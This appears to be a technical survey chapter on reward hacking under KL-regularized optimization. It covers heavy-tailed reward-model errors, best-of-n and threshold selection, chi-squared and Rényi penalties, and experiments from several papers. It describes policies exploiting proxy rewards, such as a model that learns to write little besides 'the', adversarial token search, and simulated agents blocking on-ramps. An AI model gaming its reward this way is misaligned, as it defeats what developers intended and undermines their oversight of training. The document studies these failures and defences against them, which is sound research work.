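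Normal noise alone never makes the gold reward fall. With power-law noise, the gold reward rises, peaks at only a few bits, and then falls. Nineteen more bits would bring the average gold reward almost to zero.

The reason is that a very high sum of two heavy-tailed quantities usually comes from one extreme value, whereas a high sum of two normal quantities usually comes from two moderately high ones. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (2023), an earlier forum post from the same project, illustrates this with two probability densities. If the density falls as exp(−x²), a total of 6 is e¹⁸ times as likely to come from 3 and 3 as from 6 and 0. If it falls as exp(−√x), 6 and 0 is about 2.8 times as likely as 3 and 3.

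When almost every response that passes does so because of a single extreme error, selection barely favors good responses over bad ones. At a threshold of 100, a response with a gold reward of 1 needs an error above 99, and one with a gold reward of −1 needs an error above 101. The better response is about 6% more likely to pass. Responses with a gold reward near 100 would pass without a large error, but they are too rare to matter.

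When the error's tail instead falls faster than any exponential and gold has no upper limit, stricter selection raises gold without limit. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* also includes an exercise to show that, with independent errors, selection never does worse than a random choice. This is because, for any given error, a response with more gold is at least as likely to clear the threshold.

Kwa and colleagues also simulated best-of-n sampling, with n up to 65,536. When the error was normally distributed, the gold reward rose throughout. When the error followed a lognormal distribution or a Student t distribution, which has power-law tails, the gold reward rose and then fell, usually peaking at an n of around 100 to 1,000. When the error followed a Lévy distribution, which is so heavy-tailed that it has no finite mean, the gold reward never rose appreciably.

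Gold rewards often have a ceiling, for example when an answer is either right or wrong. For this case, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) work out in *Whether or Where?* what an extremely high proxy score implies about the gold reward when errors are independent. Suppose half of all answers are right, with a gold reward of 1, and the rest have a gold reward of 0. With normal errors, almost all the answers with the very highest proxy scores are right. With Laplace errors of scale 1, which have exponential tails, 73% of them are right, and best-of-n levels off at that share. With Student t errors, the share falls back to 50%.

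Gold reward can rise over a long range of n even when the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed. In Gui and colleagues' simulations, with n up to 512, errors from t distributions with six or fewer degrees of freedom always produced a downturn. With 30 degrees of freedom the tail is still heavy, so gold reward must eventually return to its baseline, but it was still rising at n = 512. Best-of-n depends mainly on the top 1/n of responses by proxy reward, so a fault confined to the top millionth has almost no effect until n approaches a million.

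### Measuring the tails of reward models

To test whether this applies to real reward models, Kwa and colleagues examined two open ones, a 1.4-billion-parameter model from the OpenAssistant project and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They generated 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens and scored them with both models. They also had the chat model Llama 2 write 16,000 sequences of up to 133 tokens, each starting from five random tokens, and scored those with Starling.

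They compared the scores with normal and exponential distributions and applied the Hill estimator, a standard test for power-law tails. The estimator divides each of the k highest values by the (k+1)th highest and averages the logarithms of the ratios. If the tail falls as x⁻ᵃ, this average settles near 1/a over a range of k. If it keeps drifting as k changes, there is no sign of a power law.

The smaller model's scores on random text were roughly normal. So were Starling's scores on Llama's text, where the Hill estimate never settled. Starling's scores on random text were ambiguous because their upper tail was heavier than a normal distribution's and the Hill estimate stayed near 0.20 over part of the range. A stable estimate of 0.20 would match a tail of x⁻⁵. Kwa and colleagues judged the result consistent with light tails and gave it less weight because nobody would use random text as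 a reference policy.

The Hill estimator changes if one adds the same number to every score, although the zero point of a reward model is arbitrary. A larger problem is that a sample of 16,000 responses provides little information about events much rarer than one in 16,000, and the exploited rewards in the worked example occur once in 10¹² draws.

Kwa and colleagues therefore also searched for extreme scores directly, by repeatedly swapping tokens to raise Starling's score. Using the best sequence from this search 1% of the time puts a policy 13.35 nats from Llama 2. The sequence scored 2.24, so this would raise the average reward by only 0.026. (That gain requires Llama's average score to be −0.33. The paper prints it as +0.33, which would make the gain 0.019.) With normally distributed rewards, tilting by 13.35 nats would raise the average by 5.2 standard deviations.

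This calculation suggests a simple test of whether an exploit is dangerous, which is to divide the response's extra reward by its improbability in nats. This ratio matters because using a response a small fraction of the time adds roughly that fraction of its improbability to the KL divergence. The adversarial sequence gains about 2.6 points and has an improbability of 1,335 nats, or 0.002 points per nat, while the exploit in the worked example gains about 760 points per nat. Strange-looking text is so improbable under a language model that a reward model would have to score it in the hundreds or thousands for it to be worth using, and no score in the project's measurements reached 100. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger search might still find text that scores high enough.

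### Newer reward models

Later work supports the view that ordinary reward models have light tails on ordinary prompts. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that widely used open models often look approximately light-tailed on such prompts, so the main experiment had to use artificially heavy-tailed rewards.

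They also tried an attack that creates extreme rewards. A policy with 1.7 billion parameters learned to exploit a recent reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, which received the policy's raw token IDs without the prompt. Under a KL penalty, the upper tail of the rewards became heavier than that of a normal distribution. The proxy reward kept rising with KL divergence, while a second reward model's score rose and then fell. This doesn't establish that the rewards were heavy-tailed, because an exponential distribution also has a heavier tail than a normal one and isn't classed as heavy-tailed. The theorem also concerns rewards under the reference policy, not under a policy that has already learned the attack.

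Gui and colleagues tested more directly whether the highest-scoring responses are good. They took public data with 32 responses per prompt and scored the responses with 13 learned reward models on five tasks with checkable answers, including mathematics, science questions and programming. In six of the 65 combinations of reward model and task, the top-scoring eighth of responses was correct less often than the average response, and all six were on the programming task. With a reward model called Eurus, best-of-n accuracy peaked at n = 2, and by n = 32 the share of correct programs had fallen by 5.9 percentage points. With three other reward models, best-of-n reduced the share of correct programs from the start. At n = 32, selection with a 7-billion-parameter Starling model was 16.5 points worse than picking a program at random.

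Starling is also the family of reward models whose scores Kwa and colleagues found consistent with light tails, so light-tailed scores can evidently still be unreliable at the top. Gui and colleagues tested several statistics for predicting which reward models would benefit from a cap on n. One that measured only the spread of the highest scores did worse than chance, while statistics that compared scores with correct answers did very well.

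None of these experiments measured the rewards of agents doing long tasks in the world, where *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* says heavy tails are most likely. Its examples include financial returns, programs that exploit bugs in a physics simulator to get values thousands of times higher than normal, and a rater persuaded by an AI to enter an enormous number. A reward that records only whether a program passes its tests can't be heavy-tailed, because it never exceeds 1. If the reference policy passes 10% of the time, the average reward can't rise by more than 0.9. The concern with such a reward is whether the programs that pass are any good.

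### Would training find such a policy?

The theorem proves that these policies exist, but it doesn't prove that an optimizer will produce one. Kwa and colleagues agree that these are only one family of high-scoring policies. They think it is more likely that both reward and KL divergence will grow under a fixed KL penalty, in which case the gold reward may grow too. The rarity of extreme rewards also makes such a policy harder to find. In the worked example, two million responses sampled from the reference policy would have about a two-in-a-million chance of including one with a reward above 10,000.

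Training can reach extreme exploitation gradually, however, if small exploits lead to larger ones. Kwa and colleagues showed this with a model of about a billion parameters. They used a learned reward model's score as the gold reward, and formed the proxy reward by adding a heavy-tailed error that depended on how often the word "the" appeared. They then ran PPO with a KL penalty that adjusted automatically to target 0.5 nats. Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text that overused "the". Later it wrote little besides "the", and the proxy reward passed a billion. Kwa and colleagues deliberately made the error easy to exploit, and they note that clipping the rewards would have prevented this outcome.

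Zhang and colleagues made a learned reward heavy-tailed in a less contrived way, by raising each score to the sixth, eighth or tenth power while keeping its sign. With the eighth power, a score of 2 becomes 256 and a score of 3 becomes 6,561. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy using GRPO with a KL penalty, and used a stronger reward model to measure gold reward. With the transformed rewards, gold reward rose and then collapsed as the policy moved away from the reference, while proxy reward generally kept rising.

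This transformation leaves the ranking of responses unchanged, so best-of-n would choose the same responses before and after it. The damage came from the size of the rewards, which reinforcement learning uses and best-of-n ignores. Some of the damage may have come from a smaller penalty per nat relative to the reward, though, because the penalty coefficient stayed the same while the largest rewards grew enormously.

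Kwa and colleagues argue that a KL cap may make exploitation more likely than a fixed penalty does. Suppose a policy can adjust the quality of its ordinary responses, how often it exploits the proxy and how extreme each exploit is. Once the average proxy reward is 1,000, nearly all of it comes from exploits. Exploiting a tenth less often lowers the average by about 100 points, while giving up every improvement in ordinary quality may lower it by only one or two. If the policy has to free some of its KL budget to make the exploits more extreme, it loses less reward by giving up ordinary quality than by exploiting less often. Kwa and colleagues present this outcome as likely but do not prove it.

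### Errors that depend on gold

The results on threshold selection and the reassuring result about light-tailed errors assume that the proxy's error is independent of the gold reward, but the proof that a heavy-tailed proxy allows exploitation at low KL divergence does not. Real errors probably depend on the gold reward. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* notes that a more ambitious plan may both have larger effects and be harder to judge.

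If the error depends on the gold reward, light tails don't guarantee that stronger selection keeps raising the gold reward. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the gold reward is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The error is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 2 when the gold reward is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The error is therefore light-tailed and averages zero at every level of gold reward. But a very high proxy score almost always comes from a response with a gold reward between −1 and 1 and a large positive error, so the gold reward stops growing as selection gets stricter. Kwa and colleagues state that it returns to 0, but it should approach 1, because a response with a gold reward of 1 needs a smaller error to reach the same proxy score than one with a lower gold reward in that range.

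The gold reward can also fall below the baseline. In Gui and colleagues' simulations, best-of-n did worse than random selection when the proxy's errors were normally distributed and largest for the worst responses. One of the proxies that failed this way still ranked pairs of responses correctly 83% of the time.

Kwa and colleagues also favor dependence between error and true reward as the explanation for the fall in gold reward that Gao and colleagues found. If open reward models have light-tailed errors, and such errors cause no fall when they are independent of true reward, something else must explain the fall. Kwa and colleagues suggest that responses with large errors tend to have features that people dislike, though they also allow that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the ones they tested.

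### Scores with a ceiling

Any real model accepts a finite number of inputs, so its scores have a maximum and can't be heavy-tailed in the strict sense. Kwa and colleagues answer that a reward is heavy-tailed in practice if its values get large enough and a heavy-tailed distribution fits them well over that range. If the reward in the worked example were capped at 10,000, the policy that moves 0.1% of its probability to the cap would still have a KL divergence of 0.02 nats and an average reward of 11.5.

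A low ceiling on rewards solves the problem. For rewards confined to a range of width w, the square-root law limits the gain in average reward to w·√(K/2). If rewards run from 1 to 10, a policy with a KL divergence of 0.02 nats can gain at most 0.9. If the ceiling is 10,000, the limit rises to nearly 1,000, which is too high to give useful protection. The protection depends on how wide the range is compared with the ordinary variation in rewards.

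Developers can cap the proxy reward by clipping it, as researchers commonly do when training programs to play Atari games. Kwa and colleagues warn that clipping can create a new error if large values matter. For example, a trading agent with clipped profits gets the same reward for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

### How bad is "catastrophic"?

In this theory, "catastrophic" means that the gold reward ends up no better than the reference policy's. If the reference policy already writes good summaries, the optimization was a waste of effort. The outcome is worse if the reference policy is a raw pretrained model and the developer was relying on optimization to make it safe.

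The theorem is therefore weaker evidence of danger than its name implies. It proves that a small KL divergence does not guarantee a sensible proxy reward. Whether the policy does harm depends on the tails of the gold reward and on how the proxy's errors relate to that reward. Measuring proxy scores alone is not enough to determine either.

### Choosing a selection rule from the tail

In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) propose using the shape of the tail to decide how hard to select on each prompt. They compare soft best-of-n, whose weights rise exponentially with the reward, with a more cautious rule whose weights rise linearly. At a selection strength of 10, soft best-of-n gives a response that scores 1 about 150 times the weight of one that scores 0.5, while the linear rule gives it less than twice as much. Their analysis favours exponential weights when tails are light and linear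 weights when tails are heavy.

However, they call rewards "heavy-tailed" when many responses already score close to the maximum, whereas Kwa and colleagues use the term when a few responses have enormous scores. They rescale rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and assume that a response scores within u of the maximum with probability u^(1/κ), so a large κ means a heavy tail. If κ is 10, 79% of responses score above 0.9, and if κ is 0.1, one in ten billion does.

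The advice makes sense on that definition. With κ = 10 the average response already scores 0.91, so selection can add at most 0.09, and errors in the reward model may easily outweigh that gain. With κ = 0.1 the average is 0.09, so finding a rare good response can add a lot. Their introduction says that heavy tails leave "substantial headroom", which is the reverse of what the formula implies. The theoretical comparison is between upper limits on how much each rule can lose, so it doesn't prove that one rule actually loses less than the other.

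Hsu and colleagues' adaptive rule estimates κ for each prompt by applying a Hill estimator to the highest scores, and moves from exponential towards linear weights as κ grows. At the median κ across prompts, it is halfway between the two. They tested it on school and competition mathematics, multiple-choice questions and open-ended instructions, with up to 1,024 samples per prompt. As the number of samples grew, best-of-n and soft best-of-n typically improved the gold reward and then reduced it. The linear rule levelled off early, while the adaptive rule reached higher gold rewards than the linear rule and avoided the later fall.

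On the open-ended instructions, the estimates of κ varied widely across 500 prompts, so a single setting would be too aggressive for some prompts and too conservative for others. The estimates are also noisy with few samples, which Hsu and colleagues put at below about 50 responses. With 16 samples, the method estimates the tail from the top four scores.

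## Divergences that give more weight to rare events

Because KL divergence averages logarithms, it can miss a rare exploit. Other divergences start from the same probability ratio but let large ratios count for more. Write w(y) = π(y)/π₀(y) for how many times more likely a response is under the optimized policy than under the reference policy. KL divergence is the average of log w over the optimized policy's responses. Chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself:

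χ²(π ‖ π₀) = E[w] − 1.

The chi-squared divergence is the average of w over the optimized policy's responses, minus 1, where w is a response's probability under the optimized policy divided by its probability under the reference policy. Subtracting 1 makes the divergence zero when the two policies are the same. The divergence also equals E₀[(w − 1)²], which averages over the reference policy's responses. The largest log probability ratio is the logarithm of the highest w for any response, however rarely the optimized policy gives that response.

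Rényi divergence connects these measures through an adjustable order α:

D_α(π ‖ π₀) = log E[w^(α−1)] / (α − 1).

The Rényi divergence of order α becomes KL divergence as α approaches 1, equals log(1 + χ²) at α = 2, and approaches the largest log-ratio of the two policies' probabilities as α grows without limit. It never decreases as α rises. Orders below 1 give even less weight than KL divergence does to increases in the probability of rare events. Mroueh uses these orders to tighten the square-root law when the rewards of the optimized policy are also sub-Gaussian.

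### A millionfold increase

If one response becomes a million times as likely (a log-ratio of 13.8 nats) and all the others become slightly less likely, the effect on each measure depends on how likely that response was originally.

| Old probability | New probability | KL (nats) | Chi-squared | Rényi, order 2 (nats) | Largest log-ratio (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a trillion | 1 in a million | 0.00001 | 1 | 0.7 | 13.8 |
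| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 0.013 | 1,000 | 6.9 | 13.8 |
| 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10 | 1.29 | 100,000 | 11.5 | 13.8 |

The response adds 13.8 times its new probability to the KL divergence and a million times its new probability to chi-squared. A response that the policy gives once in a million attempts therefore barely changes the KL divergence but raises chi-squared from 0 to 1. The largest log-ratio is the same in every row.

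### Best-of-n in the new units

For best-of-n sampling, these measures tell much the same story as KL divergence. The density of the winner's quantile u is n·uⁿ⁻¹, so the average of w² under the reference policy is n²/(2n − 1). Subtracting 1 gives the chi-squared value in Mroueh's table of divergences:

χ² ≤ (n − 1)²/(2n − 1).

It is about n/2 for large n. Mroueh's bound for the Rényi divergence of order α is log( n^α / (α(n − 1) + 1) ) / (α − 1), which tends to log n as α grows. Like the KL formula, both are upper bounds.

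| n | KL (nats) | Rényi, order 2 (nats) | Largest log-ratio (nats) | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.83 | 1.39 | 1.3 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 3.47 | 4.16 | 31 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 6.22 | 6.91 | 499 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 10.31 | 11.00 | 29,999 |

Under best-of-n, the largest log-ratio is never more than one nat above the KL divergence. Under threshold selection, the Rényi divergence is the same at every order, because every surviving response has the same ratio. A wide gap between orders means that a policy has raised the probability of some of its responses far more than others. Reinforcement learning can produce such a gap, but best-of-n and threshold selection can't.

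### The heavy-tailed example again

The worked example in the previous section had proxy rewards that exceed t with probability t⁻³. A policy moved 0.1% of its probability onto responses scoring above 10,000, which raised its average proxy reward from 1.5 to 16.5. The table finds the best-of-n sampler that has the same value as this policy in each unit. (The formulas also work for fractional n, although nobody can draw 1.23 samples.)

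| Unit | Value for the policy | Matching best-of-n | Average proxy reward of that best-of-n |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.0197 nats | 1.23 | 1.6 |
| Rényi, order 1.5 | 6.97 nats | about 2,400 | 18 |
| Chi-squared | 1,000,000 | about 2,000,000 | 171 |
| Largest ratio | 1,000,000,000 | 1,000,000,000 | 1,354 |

The matching sample counts differ by a factor of almost a billion, although all the calculations are correct. KL divergence mainly reflects the policy's typical output, while the largest ratio depends only on the response whose probability rose by the largest factor. Choosing one of these numbers to measure the amount of optimization therefore means choosing how much weight to give rare events.

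The units can also rank policies in opposite orders. The previous section raised the threshold step by step while keeping the average proxy reward at about 16.5:

| Rewards above | Share of probability moved | KL (nats) | Chi-squared | Largest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 100,000 | 10 million |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.020 | 1 million | 1 billion |
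| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 100 million | 10 trillion |

The policy in the bottom row has changed least by KL divergence but most by the other two measures, so no conversion formula could reconcile KL divergence with them. Rényi divergence of order 1.5 gives all four policies nearly the same value, about 7 nats. The order that gives nearly equal values depends on the tail of the reward distribution. If rewards exceed t with probability t⁻ᵃ, the order is a/(a − 1), and a developer seldom knows a.

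### What chi-squared guarantees

Chi-squared divergence limits the gain in average reward without requiring the reward distribution to have light tails. Let μ and σ be the mean and standard deviation of the reward r under the reference policy.

1. The gain is E₀[w·r] − E₀[r], which equals E₀[(w − 1)(r − μ)], because w − 1 averages zero under the reference policy.
2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average product of two quantities is at most the product of their root-mean-squares.
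3. The root-mean-square of w − 1 is √χ², and that of r − μ is σ.

So E[r] − μ ≤ σ·√χ², and the same argument applied to −r gives the same limit on losses. For small changes in the policy, χ² is about twice the KL divergence K, so this limit agrees with the square-root law, σ·√(2K).

Under stronger optimization pressure, this bound becomes very loose. For best-of-1,000 sampling with normally distributed rewards, it limits the gain to 22 standard deviations, compared with 3.44 under the square-root law. In the heavy-tailed example, where σ is 0.87, the actual gain is 15. The bound limits that gain only to 866, but the square-root law gives no limit.

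The guarantee requires a finite variance. Suppose rewards exceed t with probability t⁻¹·⁵, which gives an average of 3 and an infinite variance. Moving one billionth of the probability onto rewards above 10 billion raises the average to 33, with a chi-squared divergence of only 0.001. With a higher threshold, the same gain requires an even smaller divergence, as it does for KL divergence under any heavy tail.

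More generally, Hölder's inequality, an extension of Cauchy–Schwarz, gives a limit for Rényi order α whenever the average of |r| to the power α/(α − 1) is finite. Higher orders therefore allow heavier tails. A limit based on the largest ratio requires only that the average of |r| be finite. If no response becomes more than M times as likely, the average loss from harmful responses can't grow more than M-fold. For example, under a cap of 100, an average loss of 1.5 can rise to at most 150.

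### From proxy reward to gold reward

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) use the chi-squared limit to derive a guarantee about the gold reward. They call a proxy reasonable if it has a positive correlation, ρ, with the gold reward on the behavior of a base policy, which is the reference policy. Reward hacking means ending up with less gold reward than the base policy earns.

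Rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy. The quantity "proxy minus ρ times gold" then has mean 0 and variance 1 − ρ², so the chi-squared limit applies to it directly. Rearranging gives

gold gain ≥ (1/ρ) · ( proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²)·χ²) ).

If the bracket is positive, the gold reward must have risen. The theorem is conservative because it must hold even for the worst proxy with a given correlation. With ρ = 0.6 and a normally distributed proxy reward, exponential tilting keeps the bracket positive only up to about 0.4 nats of KL divergence. But if the gold reward is also normal, it keeps rising however strong the tilt.

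Laidlaw and colleagues also change what the divergence compares. The usual penalty compares the two policies' choices of action in each state and averages the result, whereas theirs compares occupancy measures, which record how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there. The difference matters for agents that act over many steps. In a simulator of diabetes patients, a policy that tends to give slightly less insulin than the base policy is close to it in its actions, but over time the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty on action distributions can guarantee an improvement in gold reward. For a chatbot that writes single responses, the two comparisons are the same.

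They tested both changes in five environments, each with a proxy that goes wrong when optimized:

- In a traffic simulator, the proxy is average speed and the gold reward is based on commute times. An unrestrained policy blocks the on-ramps so that cars already on the highway move freely.
- In a pandemic simulator, the policy sets the level of lockdown, and the proxy omits the political cost.
- In the diabetes simulator, the proxy gives priority to saving money on insulin.
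- For a chatbot, a small reward model is the proxy and a larger one supplies the gold reward.
- In a small grid world, a robot earns proxy reward for watering tomatoes, but also for standing in a sprinkler from which every tomato appears watered.

The table lists median gold rewards over five runs, with traffic and glucose in thousands. Higher is better.

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Chatbot | Tomatoes |
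|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL over actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared over actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL over states and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | same as above | 6.86 |
| Chi-squared over states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | same as above | 9.17 |

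Optimizing the proxy without a penalty led to collapse, which every penalty prevented. On the glucose task, most of the improvement came from comparing visited states, and replacing KL with chi-squared added little. Chi-squared's advantage over KL was clearest on the tomato task. On the chatbot task, chi-squared led KL by 0.13, but the KL results had a standard deviation of 0.27 across runs.

Each figure uses the penalty strength that worked best, which a developer couldn't identify without the gold reward. Chi-squared penalties tended to work over a wider range of strengths, which may matter more in practice than the small differences at the best setting.

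Kwa and colleagues point out that KL divergence has the same weakness when it compares state occupancy, because the rewards of visited states can also be heavy-tailed, and the theorem then applies. Chi-squared divergence avoids this weakness only if the rewards have finite variance.

### Coverage and the cost of a flawed reward model

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) uses chi-squared and the largest ratio to work out how much performance is lost when the reward model is flawed. Coverage, C, is the average of w over the responses of a good policy that the developer would like to match. It equals 1 + χ², where χ² is the usual chi-squared, twice the paper's own. A small C means that the reference policy already gives most of the good policy's responses fairly often. Uniform coverage, a stricter version, is the largest w.

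The reward model's error, ε, is the root-mean-square difference between proxy and gold reward over the reference policy's responses. Every selection method provably falls short of the good policy by at least ¼·ε·√C in some case. If ε is 0.02 and C is 100, the shortfall is at least 0.05.

Cauchy–Schwarz also implies that the average size of the error on the optimized policy's responses is at most ε·√(1 + χ²), which is about 22ε for best-of-1,000. A reward model that is accurate on ordinary responses can therefore be badly wrong about the selected ones. Huang and colleagues construct cases in which best-of-n's losses grow roughly with √n.

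Best-of-n needs a large n to find good responses but a small n to avoid the reward model's errors, so its guaranteed shortfall shrinks only as ε^(2/3), ignoring logarithms. The best possible method's shortfall shrinks in proportion to ε. Making the reward model a thousand times as accurate would therefore cut the guaranteed shortfall by a factor of 100 for best-of-n and 1,000 for the best possible method. If uniform coverage is also small, best-of-n with a well-chosen n does nearly as well as any method can.

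Their alternative puts a chi-squared penalty in place of the KL penalty. The best policy under that penalty is

π(y) = π₀(y) · max(0, (r(y) − λ)/β),

where β is the penalty coefficient and λ is a cutoff that makes the probabilities add up to one. Weights rise in a straight line above the cutoff, not exponentially. With proxy rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, no response can become more than 11 times as likely, whereas exponential tilting at the same β can make one about 22,000 times as likely. The method draws n responses to estimate λ, then accepts or rejects responses at random according to their weights. Drawing more brings the output closer to a fixed policy, so the gold reward can't keep falling as n grows.

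Huang and colleagues compared this method with best-of-8,192 on mathematics and science questions, using the small language model Phi-3-Mini and four reward models. The new method was more accurate in 8 of 12 combinations of task and reward model, but the error bars overlapped in all but one. In that one, which used the smallest reward model on school arithmetic problems, accuracy was 5.6% below the reference policy's with best-of-8,192 and 0.9% above it with the new method. They also tuned β but kept n at 8,192, which favoured the new method. They suspect that the differences are small because answers are scored as right or wrong. With such scoring, a policy that picks evenly among correct answers raises the probability of each by the same factor, so average and uniform coverage are equal.

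### A reply in terms of win rate

Block, a co-author of the paper, has since published a partial rebuttal with Sriraman. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) call the assumption of a small chi-squared divergence "somewhat ad hoc". They argue that it follows from measuring the reward model's error by squared differences, and that a different measure of error would lead to a different divergence. Rescaling the reward model also changes the squared error, although best-of-n would still select the same responses.

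Another approach is to measure how often the proxy and gold rewards disagree about which of two responses is better, and to judge a policy by its win rate under the gold reward. By this standard, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is within a logarithmic factor of the best any method can achieve, though it gets worse if n is too large.

The divergence they prefer is E₀[max(0, w − M)], the amount of probability that a policy holds in excess of M times the reference policy's. For the heavy-tailed example, it is at most 0.001 for every M ≥ 1. By this measure, as by KL divergence, the policy has barely changed. That is correct for win rate, because responses that the policy gives 0.1% of the time can change its win rate by at most 0.1 percentage points, however extreme they are, but their effect on average reward can be arbitrarily large.

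With a strong enough penalty on this divergence, the best policy is again threshold selection, which keeps the top 1/M of responses by proxy reward and so applies log₂ M bits of selection. In practice, a sampler draws n responses and returns a random one from the best n/M, so with n = 10,000 and M = 100 it picks from the top 100. Increasing n with M fixed makes the threshold more accurate without raising it. Sriraman and Block also construct cases in which chi-squared selection has a much lower win rate than threshold selection.

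The two papers plot different quantities on the vertical axis, so their results don't contradict each other. Chi-squared suits a gold reward whose average matters and whose extreme values can be large. When the gold reward is only a win or a loss, chi-squared penalizes changes that can do little harm.

### The price of counting rare events

Divergences that give more weight to rare events are harder to estimate. Tilting a normally distributed reward until its average rises by four standard deviations gives a KL divergence of 8 nats, and a few hundred responses are enough to estimate it fairly well. The chi-squared divergence is e¹⁶ − 1, or about 8.9 million, and most of it comes from responses that score about four standard deviations above the tilted policy's average. Only about one in 30,000 of that policy's responses scores that high, so an estimate from 1,000 responses will usually be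 far too low. A sample gives only a lower limit on the largest probability ratio between the two policies, since the response with the highest ratio may never turn up.

Chi-squared divergence can grow exponentially with response length. If each token independently has a KL divergence of 0.01 nats, its chi-squared divergence is about 0.02, and 1 + χ² multiplies across tokens to about 20,000 for a 500-token response and about 10⁸⁶ for a 10,000-token chain of thought. Rényi divergence of order 2 is the logarithm of 1 + χ², so its values stay manageable, but it is no easier to estimate.

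Another difficulty with agents is that nobody can directly calculate how often a policy visits each state. Laidlaw and colleagues train a discriminator network to tell the two policies' behaviour apart, and use its output to estimate the log-ratio. The penalty's accuracy therefore depends on the discriminator's.

These measures can also be infinite when KL divergence is modest. If rewards follow an exponential distribution, tilting the policy until the average reward doubles gives a KL divergence of 0.31 nats but an infinite chi-squared divergence. The largest ratio is infinite for any exponential tilt of a reward with no upper limit. For a language model, the values are always finite, though they may be too large to be useful.

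A strict limit on making rare responses more likely also blocks improvements that depend on them. Suppose a model can solve one problem in a set of 1,000 only once in a million attempts, and training teaches it to solve that problem every time while leaving the rest unchanged. Averaged over the set, the KL divergence is 0.014 nats and chi-squared is about 1,000, almost the same as for the response in the earlier table that went from one in a billion to one in a thousand. If that response is an exploit, a chi-squared limit that prevents the change would also prevent the model from learning to solve the problem.

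Laidlaw and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem has the same problem. If the only way to improve is to visit a state that the base policy never visits, the divergence is infinite and the theorem guarantees no improvement. They also construct environments in which a policy could raise both rewards while staying within states the base policy visits, but no such policy makes their bound positive.

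Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, report that the chi-squared method of Huang and colleagues is "overly conservative in practice" because it keeps out better responses that are only slightly unusual. They attribute this to the method restraining the whole distribution, whether or not a particular unusual response is likely to exploit the reward model. Their own method lowers the scores of individual responses that seem unfamiliar to the reward model, which uses information that no divergence between the two policies contains.
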